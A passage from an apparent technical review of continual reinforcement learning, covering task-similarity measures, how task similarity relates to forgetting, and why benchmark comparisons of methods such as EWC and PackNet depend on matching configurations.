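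On Continual World, the weights varied between masks and between layers of the network. For example, the second mask had a high weight in the input layer on tasks 4 and 7. If the numbering starts at one, the second mask corresponds to push wall, and tasks 4 and 7 are push back and push. In the transfer matrix, training on push wall helped a lot with push back (0.76) but not with push (−0.04). This mismatch may mean little, because the two studies used different learners and the one that reported mask weights had only three runs, but it is still a reason not to treat a high weight as proof of useful similarity.

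### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods calculate similarity during training and use it to decide what to reuse. *FAST* (Capurso, Piccoli and Bacciu, 2025) compares tasks using both video frames and text. One network turns four consecutive frames into a list of numbers, and a language model, BERT, does the same for a short description of the task. The method joins these into one list per task and compares tasks by the *cosine similarity* of their lists, which is high when the lists, treated as vectors, point in similar directions. If the most similar earlier task scores above a threshold, the agent acts with that task's policy for a while and trains its new policy on the resulting data.

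On three driving and racing tasks, this gave results competitive with training from scratch in far fewer steps. The description matters because two tasks can look alike but have different goals. However, someone has to write the description, and similar wording does not guarantee that a policy for one task will help with another.

Huang, Shan and Li (2025), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Similarity-Driven Weighting by Large Models*, gave language models descriptions of the tasks and asked them to write code that calculates how similar the tasks are. GPT-4o's code compares screen images and the agent's action probabilities and estimates of future reward. GPT-3.5's code combines similar information and the episode's return into one vector and uses cosine similarity. Both therefore measure the agent's reactions as well as the tasks.

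The models also wrote rules that turn similarity into training settings, including the proportion of old experience to replay. As similarity rises from 0 to 1, this proportion falls from 1.0 to 0.8 in GPT-4o's rule but rises from 0.5 to 1.0 in GPT-3.5's. Both versions had positive transfer on 15 MiniHack tasks, scoring 0.290 with GPT-4o and 0.194 with GPT-3.5, compared with 0.217 for EWC and −0.330 for CLEAR. These scores are poor evidence that the similarity numbers were right, because they measure the whole training method and opposite rules both gave positive transfer.

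In Nath and colleagues' 2025 study of agents that share policies, each task in a series of image-sequence tasks was most similar to the one that followed it, but the agents gave more weight to the earliest, most basic tasks. For example, an agent learning task 5 gave the most weight to task 0. The agents also preferred policies that had reached a high score early, so policy quality mattered as well as task similarity. On MiniGrid, tasks with matching maps did not score as more similar than tasks of the same type, which suggests that the similarity measure responded more to how a task works than to its layout.

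AMSC, a 2026 method from Nath and colleagues, is the newest test of the ideal. It collects states, actions and rewards as the agent trains, and calculates how far this experience would have to shift to match a fixed reference set. This produces a list of numbers for each task, and AMSC compares the lists by cosine similarity. It then drops the less similar tasks and weights the masks of the rest by their similarity. The agent can start reusing old masks as soon as it has collected enough experience, without first learning the weights.

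Nath and colleagues separately measured transfer between pairs of tasks and found that it tended to be higher where these similarities were higher. The whole-task distances between mazes had no such consistent link to transfer. AMSC's measure is also available during training. The method's forward transfer was high, at 0.94 on the 28 CT-graph tasks and 0.54 on 16 MiniGrid tasks.

These sequences probably made prediction easier, because both consist of families of tasks and each family presents observations in its own way. A measure that only identified the family would separate many useful sources from useless ones. AMSC also ranks old tasks against each other, so it always selects at least one, even if none is a good match. *FAST* uses a threshold to avoid this.

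Continual World has no such families, and similarity-based weights did worse there than learned ones. AMSC gives each old task a single weight for the whole network. Nath and colleagues suggest that these robot-arm tasks may need different weights in different layers, which fits the uneven mask coefficients that Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues found on the same tasks.

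## Are similar tasks forgotten more or less than dissimilar ones?

Two simple arguments lead to opposite answers. If two tasks are similar, much of what solves the old one also solves the new one, so training on the new task should preserve the old skill. But similar tasks also rely on the same network weights, so training on the new task should overwrite the old skill, while training on a very different task would leave it mostly intact.

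Experiments on image classification suggest that each argument is right at one end of the scale. Learning a nearly identical task helps preserve performance on the earlier one, learning a very different task barely affects it, and forgetting is worst in between. Most of the evidence, and nearly all of the theory, comes from supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with correct answers. There is much less evidence from reinforcement learning.

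### The peak at intermediate similarity

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) starts from two experiments whose results seem to contradict each other. Both used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the first, a network learned to distinguish two classes of objects, such as ships and trucks, and then learned another pair of classes. It forgot the first pair less when the new pair were also objects than when they were animals. In the second, a network began with four classes, two of animals and two of objects. When it then learned a new pair of object classes, it forgot the old objects more than the old animals.

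Ramasesh and colleagues attribute this to which classes the network had learned to distinguish. Training only on ships and trucks doesn't require a network to represent animals and objects differently, so it represents even an animal task fairly similarly. A network trained on all four classes has learned to separate animals from objects, so learning new objects has little effect on what it learned about animals.

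They made this precise with a simplified model. Their measurements had shown that the layers near the output change most during training on a new task, so the model freezes the earlier layers and treats them as a fixed set of features g. Only the last layer's weights change. One training step on the new task then changes the network's output for an old image x by

Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) ∂L/∂f(x′),

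where the sum runs over the new images x′, η is the learning rate and L is the error on the new task. The overlap Θ(x, x′) is the sum of g(x)g(x′) over all features, and it is large when the two images activate the same features.

Forgetting therefore requires both overlap between the tasks and error on the new one. If old and new images share no features, Θ is zero and the old outputs don't change. If the new task is identical to the old one, the overlap is large, but the network already gives the right answers, so training changes little. Tasks of intermediate similarity have enough overlap and error to cause forgetting.

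To test how task similarity affects forgetting, Ramasesh and colleagues blended an old task with a new one. Each training image for the new task was λ parts new image and 1 − λ parts old image, with the labels mixed in the same proportion. At λ = 0 the network continued with the old task, and at λ = 1 it trained on a dissimilar one. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate values of λ.

Low forgetting at λ = 0 is expected, because nothing has changed there. The fall in forgetting towards λ = 1 is more informative, but it may have depended on how the network learned the old task. Ramasesh and colleagues had added an "other" class of unrelated images to that task to make the network represent unfamiliar images differently. They found separately that such a class can reduce forgetting. Without it, forgetting might have kept rising as the tasks became less similar.

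### Similar inputs and similar answers

*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) studies the question in a model simple enough to analyze mathematically. A *teacher* is a fixed network that defines a task by giving the correct output for any input. A *student* network learns to imitate one teacher and then another. When the teacher changes, the student keeps its first-layer weights but gets a new output head.

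In the simplest version, each teacher has one hidden neuron and the student has two, so the student has room for both tasks. The similarity V is the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' input weights, so V is 0 if the weights are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Lee and colleagues derived equations that predict the student's error throughout training, and simulations closely matched them.

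Forgetting again peaked at intermediate similarity. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student can give each of two perpendicular teachers its own neuron, but has trouble separating partly similar teachers.

The answer also depended on how long after the switch forgetting was measured. With perpendicular teachers, the student's error on the old task stayed low for a while and then rose somewhat. With identical teachers, it rose quickly at first and then levelled off at a fairly low value. An experimenter who tested only right after the switch might conclude that identical tasks cause the most forgetting.

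Tasks can also be similar in the features they use or in how those features lead to an answer. Deciding whether a digit is odd and deciding whether it is greater than 4 can use the same features of the image but need different answers. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features, but the final step from features to answer can be the same. Lee and colleagues call these feature similarity and readout similarity, and varied them separately in simulations of larger networks. At most fixed levels of one, forgetting was greatest at an intermediate level of the other. The temporary loss was smallest when tasks had different features and identical readouts, while the loss at the end of training was smallest when the tasks were identical.

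Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, obtained a short formula for retention in a linear network with a single set of output weights. If a is the correlation between the two tasks' input features and b is the correlation between their readouts, then

retention = 1 − a²(a² − 2ab + 1).

A value of 1 means the network has kept everything, 0 means it does no better on the old task than before any training, and a negative value means it does worse than that. The table gives some values calculated from the formula.

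| Feature similarity a | Unrelated readouts (b = 0) | Partly similar readouts (b = 0.5) | Identical readouts (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Only the last column has its lowest retention in the middle, and the dip is small. The formula gives this dip only when b is above about 0.94. Below that, more similar inputs always mean more forgetting. Forgetting is worst when familiar inputs need new answers, which also makes the new task harder to learn. New inputs with familiar answers cause little forgetting.

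This distinction carries over to reinforcement learning. Moving the goal in a CT-graph is close to the worst case, because it causes the interference that Kessler and colleagues describe, while giving the same maze new images is close to the harmless case. However, the formula describes a linear network that learns from correct answers, so it can be used to make predictions about reinforcement learning but not as evidence about it.

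Forgetting also depends on the size of the network. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear model in which the answers stay the same but a fraction α of the input dimensions is randomly rotated. If the model has far more weights than it needs, the worst-case forgetting, suitably scaled, is α²(1 − α)². This is zero for identical tasks, rises to 1/16 at α = 0.5 and returns to zero when every dimension is rotated. The loss of retention in Hiratani's formula with identical readouts follows the same curve. If the model has only just enough weights, forgetting is 2α, so it keeps rising as the tasks become less similar.

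Goldfarb and colleagues found the same interaction in neural networks trained on images with rearranged pixels. Experiments on the same pairs of tasks could therefore show either a peak or a steady rise in forgetting, depending on network size.

Results for two tasks may not hold for longer sequences either. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023), another linear analysis, gives a two-task case where greater similarity reduces interference, and a four-task example where making tasks less similar reduces forgetting.

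### A direct test in reinforcement learning

Graham (2023) looked for a relationship between task similarity and forgetting in reinforcement learning itself. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* is a master's dissertation from University College London, posted online in August 2026. Its tasks are mazes generated from Voronoi diagrams, which divide a plane into cells around a set of points, with each location assigned to its nearest point. The corners of the cells are the states, and the edges between them are the possible moves. The agent has to get from the westernmost corner to the easternmost in as few steps as possible, ideally by a shortcut through the middle.

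The outer points are the same in every maze, while 3, 5 or 15 points in the middle can move. To make a related maze, Graham mixed the original positions of these points, x₀, with a second random set, x₁:

x = cos(πα/2) x₀ + sin(πα/2) x₁.

The experiment used ten values of α, from 0.025 to 0.25. The agent trained for 2,500 episodes on the original maze and 2,500 on the altered one, then returned to the original. Graham measured forgetting as the absolute difference between the number of steps the agent took in the original maze before and after training on the altered one. Graham measured how different the two mazes were by averaging two distances, one based on the areas of the cells and one on the positions of their corners.

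Graham ran 100 trials at each of the three maze sizes. Forgetting varied widely, with some differences reaching about 7,000 steps. In the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was highest for the most similar and the most different mazes, whereas in image classification it peaks at intermediate similarity. But few mazes fell at these extremes, so a handful of very long walks could have produced the pattern. In the largest size, average forgetting was roughly the same at all levels of similarity.

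Graham found no statistically significant independent effect of similarity on forgetting, and suggested that similarity and complexity might act together. The differences between the three sizes do not establish this, because noise and the uneven spread of similarities could also explain them.

Several features of the design would make a real effect hard to see. The agent's task depends only on which corners are connected, but the distance measure depends on areas and positions. Graham would have preferred to count the changes needed to turn one maze into the other, but this required too much computation. The range of similarity was also narrow. Even at α = 0.25, the positions of the inner points correlate at 0.92 with the originals, so a peak at intermediate similarity could lie largely outside the range. And because forgetting is measured as an absolute difference, an agent that got better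 at the old maze counts as having forgotten it.

The final test also added noise, because an agent that had forgotten nothing could still wander for a long time. The agent chose its moves partly at random, favouring those with higher estimated values, and these values shrink by a tenth with each step away from the goal. By a rough calculation from Graham's settings, an agent with perfect estimates, 20 steps from the goal, would choose the best move only about 1.3 times as often as turning back.

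### Why a table may forget differently

Graham's agent used Q-learning with a table instead of a neural network. The table stores an estimate of future reward for each move in each state. When the agent tries a move in the new maze, it updates only the estimate for that move in that state. In terms of the model from Ramasesh and colleagues, each state has its own feature, so the overlap between any two different states is zero.

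In a neural network, by contrast, an update for one state also changes the estimates for other states that activate the same features, including states the agent no longer visits. The explanations for the peak in image classification depend on this partial overlap in features, so they give little reason to expect the same peak in a table.

An agent that stores its estimates in a table can still forget. If a state appears in both mazes but the best move from it differs, the new estimate replaces the old one. Q-learning also calculates each estimate partly from the estimates for the next state, so changing one entry can change others along the route.

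Forgetting can also occur without shared weights. When the goal moves and everything else looks the same, the agent tends to follow its old route, find no reward at the end, and lower its estimates along the way. If the new task has entirely new states, the agent never revisits the old route, so its old estimates stay intact. Similar tasks could therefore cause more forgetting than dissimilar ones in reinforcement learning, even for a tabular agent.

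Graham's null result is therefore compatible with the findings on neural networks. It does not rule out an effect of similarity, but any effect was too small or too irregular to stand out in this set-up. Graham limits the conclusions to table-based learning on deterministic graphs and proposes repeating the work with deep Q-learning.

### An interfering task in the middle

Wołczyk and colleagues found on Continual World that an interfering task can reduce how much an earlier task helps a later one. They used eight task sequences, A → B → C, in which A helps with C more than B does. The table compares forward transfer to C from A alone, from B alone, and from A followed by B.

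| Sequence (A → B → C) | A → C | B → C | All three: fine-tuning | All three: PackNet | All three: EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push → window close → hammer | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.21 | −0.50 |
| Hammer → window close → faucet close | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Stick pull → push back → push wall | 0.21 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.28 | −0.31 |
| Push wall → shelf place → push back | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
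| Faucet close → shelf place → push back | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Stick pull → peg unplug side → stick pull | 0.42 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Window close → handle press side → peg unplug side | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Faucet close → shelf place → peg unplug side | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The amount of transfer lost varied a lot between sequences. Fine-tuning kept almost all of the transfer in four sequences, all ending in push back or peg unplug side, which gain from most other tasks. It kept almost none in the sequence from hammer to faucet close.

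PackNet's results are the most surprising. Its frozen weights preserve what it learned on A, yet its average transfer to C was only 0.19, less than half that of fine-tuning. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the pattern of active weights from B may be enough to make learning on C start badly.

These experiments provide little evidence about how similarity affects forgetting. Wołczyk and colleagues selected B for how little it helps with C, not for how much it resembles A, and they measured learning on C rather than retention of A. Some of the transfer values they used to select B are also very uncertain. For example, transfer from handle press side to peg unplug side is −0.01, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.50.

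### Training on a wider range of tasks

The newest controlled evidence from deep reinforcement learning concerns the variety of tasks an agent trains on. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built Banyan, a grid world where an agent transforms and combines objects to make a goal object. The agent sees the map and the goal object but has to discover the recipe. The experimenter can separately vary the map, the objects and the recipe's structure, meaning its steps and how they depend on each other. The rules for what each combination produces never change.

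Seth and colleagues trained PPO and PQN (a relative of DQN) agents on one set of tasks, then on a new set, and then retested them on the first. Agents retained the first set markedly better when it contained more recipe structures, but more maps or objects made no visible difference. A likely reason is that an agent can apply one order of steps to many maps and objects but has to learn a new order for each structure, which forces it to acquire more general knowledge.

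They then trained PPO agents on ten sets in a row, mostly with three seeds. With 256 maps and 256 recipe structures in each set, success on the first set rose from about 0.77 after its own training to 0.93 at the end, without further practice on it. But success on new sets almost stopped improving, rising from 0.79 on the third to 0.81 on the tenth. With 16 maps and 16 structures, success on new sets rose from 0.69 to 0.94.

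The gain on the first set disappeared when each set had its own output head, although separate heads are a standard way to reduce interference. A shared head may hurt performance when tasks need conflicting actions but improve it when they share general rules.

The same broad pattern appeared in Kinetix, a collection of physics puzzles, where agents forgot the first set of tasks after training on small sets but improved on it after training on very large ones. These results fit the idea that shared structure protects old skills. They do not test for a peak at intermediate similarity, because Seth and colleagues varied the number of tasks in each set, not the similarity between sets of a fixed size.

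### What would settle the question?

A decisive experiment would use one task family and vary only the similarity between an old task and a new one. It would need perhaps five or more levels of similarity, from an exact repeat to nothing in common, because a peak is hard to distinguish from noise with only two or three. In a CT-graph of depth 5 with a different image at every fork, a new goal can share zero to four turns with the old one, and the experimenter could also replace none, some or all of the images. Varying both would test whether familiar images with new correct actions are as harmful as Hiratani's formula suggests.

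The new tasks would have to be equally difficult, which rules out making the CT-graph deeper. Training agents from scratch on each new task would check that the tasks take equally long to learn. The experimenter should compare agents that have trained for the same number of steps, and also agents that have reached the same success rate on the new task. Otherwise an agent might seem to remember well only because it never learned the new task.

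The experiment needs several learners because the theory predicts different curves for different networks. A useful selection would include small and large networks, shared and separate output heads, and at least two learning algorithms. A tabular agent would help separate forgetting caused by the loss of the old reward from forgetting caused by shared weights. Frequent tests on the old task would capture both the lowest score and the final one. Each level of similarity would need enough seeds to distinguish a real peak in forgetting from a few bad runs.

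## Why can two methods be compared only on the same configuration?

A score depends on both the method and the test, so a reader can attribute a difference between two scores to the methods only if both took the same test. Soltoggio and colleagues warn about this in their own environment, the CT-graph: "Different algorithms can be compared only if they are tested on the same configurations."

The CT-graph's settings file has 16 entries. The common values that Soltoggio and colleagues list for them include five depths, two branching factors, three wait probabilities, and two options each for the reward at the fail state, the noise on the reward, the images at forks and the images in wait states. These alone allow 5 × 2 × 3 × 2⁴ = 480 different graphs, and users also choose the goals, the image set and the order of the tasks.

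### What a configuration contains

In the software that Powers and colleagues published with CORA, an *experiment* holds everything that should stay the same between runs, such as the tasks, their order, their length and the size of the observations. A *policy* holds everything the algorithm controls. This division works for comparing whole agents. A comparison of two mechanisms for preventing forgetting must also use the same reinforcement learner with both, because a good mechanism on a weak learner can score lower than a poor mechanism on a strong one.

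An environment's name doesn't specify most of its parameters. MiniGrid has seven actions, but Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues kept only turn left, turn right and move forward because their tasks needed no others. An agent acting at random with all seven would waste four steps in seven. Someone who kept the default actions would therefore be running a harder test under the same task names.

The choice of tasks affects results even within one catalogue. Wołczyk and colleagues ran some of their methods on 30 Meta-World tasks as well as on the ten in CW10. EWC's final success rate fell from 0.66 on CW10 to 0.44 on the 30 tasks, and PackNet's fell from 0.83 to 0.70. The 30-task runs used random task orders, which may explain part of the drop.

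The number of training steps per task affects how well agents learn, and it also changes the score the same performance receives. Suppose a reference agent trained on a single task fails for 300,000 steps and then always succeeds. Over 1 million steps, the area under its learning curve is 0.7, and an agent that never succeeds gets a forward transfer of −2.3 by Continual World's formula. Over 10.24 million steps, the reference agent's area is 0.97, and an agent that never succeeds gets about −33.

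Researchers also count steps differently. Progress & Compress learns each task in one phase and merges what it learned with earlier knowledge in a second. The original paper used a full budget of experience for each phase. Powers and colleagues used half for each, so that every method got the same total, and they suggest this may be why the method did worse in their tests.

Two agents with the same base learner can still differ in what the added mechanism protects. SAC trains an actor, which picks the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Wołczyk and colleagues applied EWC's penalty to the actor alone. When they penalised changes to the critic too, average performance was much worse. Both versions are EWC on top of SAC, so a results table could list them under the same name.

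Results also depend on how the agent is told which task it is doing. On CW10, Wołczyk and colleagues compared separate output heads for each task with a single head that received the task's number as an extra input. EWC's forgetting rose from 0.03 with separate heads to 0.14 with the single head, and its forward transfer fell from 0.02 to −0.25. PackNet still forgot almost nothing, but its forward transfer fell from 0.38 to 0.24. EWC also did poorly with a single head on CT8, so Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues gave it separate heads in their main tests and used a single head for the other methods.

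Emptying the replay buffer when the task changed lowered SAC's transfer on the robot tasks. PPO trains on fresh experience and has no replay buffer, so the two methods can't be compared with this setting held fixed.

The same agents can get different results under different scoring rules. Powers and colleagues scored the same Procgen runs by both of CORA's transfer rules. IMPALA scored 0.8 and CLEAR 0.7 under the original rule, which uses the untrained agent as its baseline. They scored −0.1 and 0.0 under the later rule, which counts only the change caused by the latest game.

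Researchers also choose how an agent selects its actions during a test. Powers and colleagues had their IMPALA-based agents take the most likely action, while Wołczyk and colleagues had theirs sample actions from the policy. Wołczyk and colleagues found that this choice made little difference on their robot tasks, but it could matter more on other tasks.

### The same methods on four task sequences

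Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues ran the same methods on several sequences, so their results are a good illustration. Two of their methods reuse old masks. The linear combination (LC) starts with equal weights on the old masks and the new one, and the balanced linear combination (BLC) gives the new mask half the weight. PPO was the base learner throughout, and the table shows forward transfer calculated with Continual World's formula. CW10 had three runs per method and the other sequences had five.

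| Method | CT8 | CT12 | MiniGrid | CW10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, fine-tuned | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.40 | −4.06 |
| EWC | −0.23 | −0.11 | −1.04 | −7.39 |
| LC | 0.46 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| BLC | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.27 | −0.61 |

LC appears to speed up the learning of new tasks in the CT-graph columns but not in the other two, although both negative scores have 95% confidence intervals that include zero.

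It is hard to say why LC did worse on MiniGrid, because so much changed at once. MiniGrid has different observations, and its reward shrinks with every step the agent takes. It also had ten tasks instead of CT8's eight, and the agent trained on each for 256,000 steps instead of 102,400. On CW10, LC and BLC used masks with continuous values, because masks that only switch connections on or off almost completely failed there.

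A fifth sequence, the eight CT-graph tasks that grow from depth 2 to depth 5, allows a cleaner comparison with CT8 because it has the same number of tasks, base learner, steps per task and scoring rule. Transfer was significantly higher for BLC on CT8 and for LC on the deepening graphs. Two papers that each used one of these sequences would recommend different methods, each with sound evidence.

Transfer scores also depend on the reference. LC and BLC scored 0.34 on the first task of CT8 and 0.50 on the first task of CT12, even though there was no earlier task to transfer from. The reference was an ordinary PPO network without masks, so some of the apparent transfer is probably the masked network learning these tasks faster.

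A fairer reference for LC and BLC is an agent that learns each mask independently. This comparison is possible because Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues also measured how many steps each method needed to reach 75% of the best possible performance on a task.

| Method | Average steps on CT8 | Average steps on CT12 |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 41,000 | 31,000 |
| Independent masks | 24,000 | 22,000 |
| LC | 20,000 | 13,000 |
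| BLC | 10,000 | 8,000 |

LC needed about a sixth fewer steps than independent masks on CT8 and about two fifths fewer on CT12. But its forward transfer scores, 0.46 and 0.50, suggest that it helped about equally on both.

LC's average on CT8 also hides a setback on the fifth task, where it needed 39,000 steps while independent masks needed 25,000. If the tasks use the goals from left to right, the first four all require a left turn at the first fork, and the fifth is the first to require a right. LC would have looked considerably better on a sequence of only the first four goals.

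### Why totals from CT8 and CT12 don't match up

Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues also give each method a total score for the whole run. They tested the agent on every task in the sequence at regular intervals, and the total is the sum of the rewards from all these tests.

The settings used on the CT-graph imply 20 tests during each task. An agent that learned every task immediately and never forgot one would score 1 in each test during the first task, 2 in each test during the second, and so on. Its total would be 20 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 720 on CT8 and 20 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = 1,560 on CT12.

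| Method | CT8 total | Share of 720 | CT12 total | Share of 1,560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, fine-tuned | 147.0 | 20.4% | 378.4 | 24.3% |
| EWC | 661.2 | 91.8% | 1,565.0 | 100.3% |
| Independent masks | 701.2 | 97.4% | 1,535.0 | 98.4% |
| LC | 702.0 | 97.5% | 1,544.6 | 99.0% |
| BLC | 716.8 | 99.6% | 1,558.2 | 99.9% |

Every total is more than twice as high on CT12 as on CT8. If one paper reported only BLC's 716.8 on CT8 and another reported only the independent masks' 1,535.0 on CT12, the weaker method would appear twice as good.

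Dividing by the perfect agent's total removes the effect of the number of tasks and tests, but not the effect of difficulty. All the tasks in CT8 come from a depth-3 graph, but four of the tasks in CT12 come from a depth-2 graph, where a random agent finds the reward nine times as often. The total also gives more weight to early tasks. In CT8, the first task can add to the score in all 160 tests, but the last can do so in only 20.

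The amount of forgetting also seems to differ between the two sequences. An agent that could do only its current task would score at most 160 on CT8 and 240 on CT12. Fine-tuned PPO scored 147 on CT8 but 378 on CT12, as if it could do about 1.6 tasks at a time. CT12 alternates between two graphs for most of its length, so perhaps learning a goal in one graph doesn't always make the agent forget the route in the other.

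BLC beat EWC on CT8 by 716.8 to 661.2, while EWC was slightly ahead on CT12, by 1,565.0 to 1,558.2. The evidence that the ranking reverses is weak because EWC's results varied a lot between runs. Its 95% interval on CT8 reaches 725, above BLC's mean, and on CT12 it runs from about 1,473 to 1,657.

EWC's total on CT12 was level with BLC's, even though EWC learned new tasks much more slowly and so must have lost more points while learning. It probably made up the difference by earning some reward on tasks before their turn came, which would also explain why its mean was above 1,560. The total alone isn't enough to distinguish this from good retention.

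### EWC on the same ten robot tasks

Studies disagree most sharply about how well EWC performs on Continual World. In the mask study, EWC almost completely failed on CW10, with a total of 8.6 and a forward transfer of −7.39, but it was one of the better methods in Wołczyk and colleagues' own tests.

Their main results are for CW20, which has twice as many tasks, but they also tested CW10, where EWC ended with an average success rate of 0.66, second only to PackNet's 0.83, and a forward transfer of 0.05. The success rate still can't be compared with the total of 8.6, because it is measured at the end of training, while the total is summed over the whole run. But by the same arithmetic as for the CT-graph, a perfect agent's total on CW10 would be about 550, so 8.6 is very low.

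Both studies used the same ten tasks in the same order, and much of the rest was different.

| Setting | Wołczyk and colleagues | Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base learner | SAC | PPO |
| Steps per task | 1 million | 10.24 million |
| Meta-World version | 1 | 2 |
| Numbers in each observation | 12 | 39 |
| Hidden layers in the actor | 4 layers of 256 units | 2 layers of 128 units |
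| Output heads | One per task | One per task |
| Strength of EWC's penalty | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs per method | 20 | 3 |

EWC probably didn't fail for lack of training, since it had about ten times as many steps per task in the study where it failed. The long training does help explain why its transfer score was so extreme. An agent that never succeeds gets −30 when the reference succeeds in about 97% of attempts over the whole of training, which can happen when the reference learns a task early in a very long run. EWC scored −30.07 on window close and −17.60 on handle press side, and these two tasks account for almost two thirds of its total loss.

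A method that fails completely, however, is not penalized if the reference fails too, which probably explains why EWC scored 0.00 on push back and stick pull. In Wołczyk and colleagues' CW20 tests, which used shorter training, no method averaged below −2.92 on any task. The gap between 0.05 and −7.39 is therefore a poor measure of how much worse EWC learned with PPO.

The best clue is that PPO also did badly without EWC. On CW10, fine-tuned PPO had a forward transfer of −4.06, compared with 0.32 for fine-tuned SAC. SAC forgot the old robot tasks but kept learning new ones, with an average success rate of about 0.84 right after training on each. PPO had trouble learning many of the later tasks even without EWC limiting changes to its weights. EWC may have made this worse, but that is uncertain because the intervals for PPO and EWC overlap.

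Three runs are also very few for results this noisy. On the first task, EWC has no earlier knowledge to protect, so it should behave like PPO learning from scratch, and both should have transfer scores near zero. They did on CT8, where PPO scored −0.03 and EWC scored −0.04. On CW10, however, PPO scored −0.87 and EWC scored −3.01.

The change of Meta-World version is harder to assess. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues chose version 2 because it corrected problems in version 1's reward functions. The task names match apart from the version number, but in version 2 the agent learns from different rewards and receives more than three times as many numbers in each observation. Using the same penalty strength also does not guarantee the same protection, because the penalty competes with the base learner's training objective, and PPO's objective has a different scale from SAC's.

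The base learner is the most likely cause, given how badly PPO did alone, but these two studies can't establish that. Testing it would require running EWC with both SAC and PPO on the same version of Meta-World, with the same number of steps and the same network. Until then, a claim that EWC does well or badly on Continual World is incomplete unless it specifies the configuration.

### A configuration copied on purpose

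On Procgen, by contrast, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues copied CORA's test. They used the same six games in the same order and went through them five times, with 5 million steps per game in each pass. As in CORA, they trained on 200 levels, tested on the full range of levels, and used IMPALA as the base learner. They kept CORA's settings for the existing methods and reran everything instead of reusing old scores.

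This allowed a much more specific finding than the one on CW10. On the full range of levels, LC's total score was 12,378, significantly higher than CLEAR's 8,448. On the training levels, the scores were 12,488 and 11,706, which is not a significant difference. LC's advantage over CLEAR was therefore mostly in handling unfamiliar levels. That fits an earlier result from Powers and colleagues in CORA, where CLEAR did much worse on unfamiliar levels of two of the games, Dodgeball and Fruitbot.

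Independent masks scored 12,222 on the full range of levels, almost the same as LC, so combining old masks did not measurably help in this experiment. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues suggest that there is little to reuse between games this different.

Repeating the old methods is a way to check whether the two teams ran the same test. The table compares transfer by the same rule, which counts only the change caused by the latest game. The scores are averages over all 15 pairs of an earlier and a later game, and a score of 1 means a change of 10% of the agent's best return.

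| Method | Powers and colleagues, five runs | Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Online EWC | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Progress & Compress | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| CLEAR | 0.0 | −0.5 |

The averages are close, but a reader who took IMPALA's score of 0.8 from CORA's summary table, which uses the other rule, would wrongly think that the second team had failed to reproduce it.

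Results for individual pairs of games agree less well. Both teams found that training on Dodgeball made IMPALA, online EWC and CLEAR clearly worse at Ninja, a game they had not yet trained on. But in CORA, training on Climber raised CLEAR's score on Bigfish by 4.9, and Powers and colleagues suggested that the two games share a side view and the skill of collecting things. In the repeat, the same training lowered CLEAR's score by 0.8, and IMPALA's gain on this pair shrank from 5.7 to 1.7. With so few runs, a single entry in a transfer table is weak evidence for a theory about what two games have in common.

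The copied test still treated the agents differently. The mask agents received the task identity, so they always used the right mask, while the other agents had to recognise each game from the screen. Procgen's games look very different from one another, so recognising them is probably easy, but the masks also kept each game's solution separate. Another weakness is that the total score adds up raw rewards from games with different scales, so a method can gain a lot by doing well on one high-scoring game.

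### What a paper has to report

Even a single paper may use the same name for two configurations. Wołczyk and colleagues report PackNet's forward transfer on CW10 as 0.21 in one table and 0.38 in two others, all for the standard task order. The confidence intervals are far apart, so some setting probably differed between the runs.

Written descriptions also contain slips. In their appendix, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues give both graphs in CT12 a depth of 2, although a graph with two branches and eight goals must have a depth of 3. A reader can correct this with the CT-graph's formulas, but would have no way to spot a wrong step count. Published code and configuration files are the best protection against such errors. For another team to repeat a test, they need:

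- the environment's version and all its parameters, including the seeds that generate images or levels and any changes to the actions or rewards
- the full list of tasks in order, and how many times the agent goes through it
- the training steps per task, and whether every phase of training counts towards them
- the base learner, its network and settings, and which parts of the network the added mechanism protects
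- whether the agent knows the task identity during training and testing, and how many output heads it has
- what happens at a task change to the replay buffer, the optimiser and exploration
- the exact scoring formula and the agent used as the single-task reference
- how often tests take place, how many episodes each one has, and whether the agent samples its actions
- the number of runs, with the test scores for every task over time, so that others can apply a different formula

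## Does a shared task sequence make a comparison fair?

The better of two methods can still lose when both learn the same tasks in the same order, for the same number of steps and under the same scoring rule. Its designers may have tuned it less, frozen different layers of the network or drawn unlucky random seeds. The task order may also suit the other method better. The evidence is strongest for the effect of tuning, though much of it comes from outside lifelong reinforcement learning.

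### Settings that depend on the future

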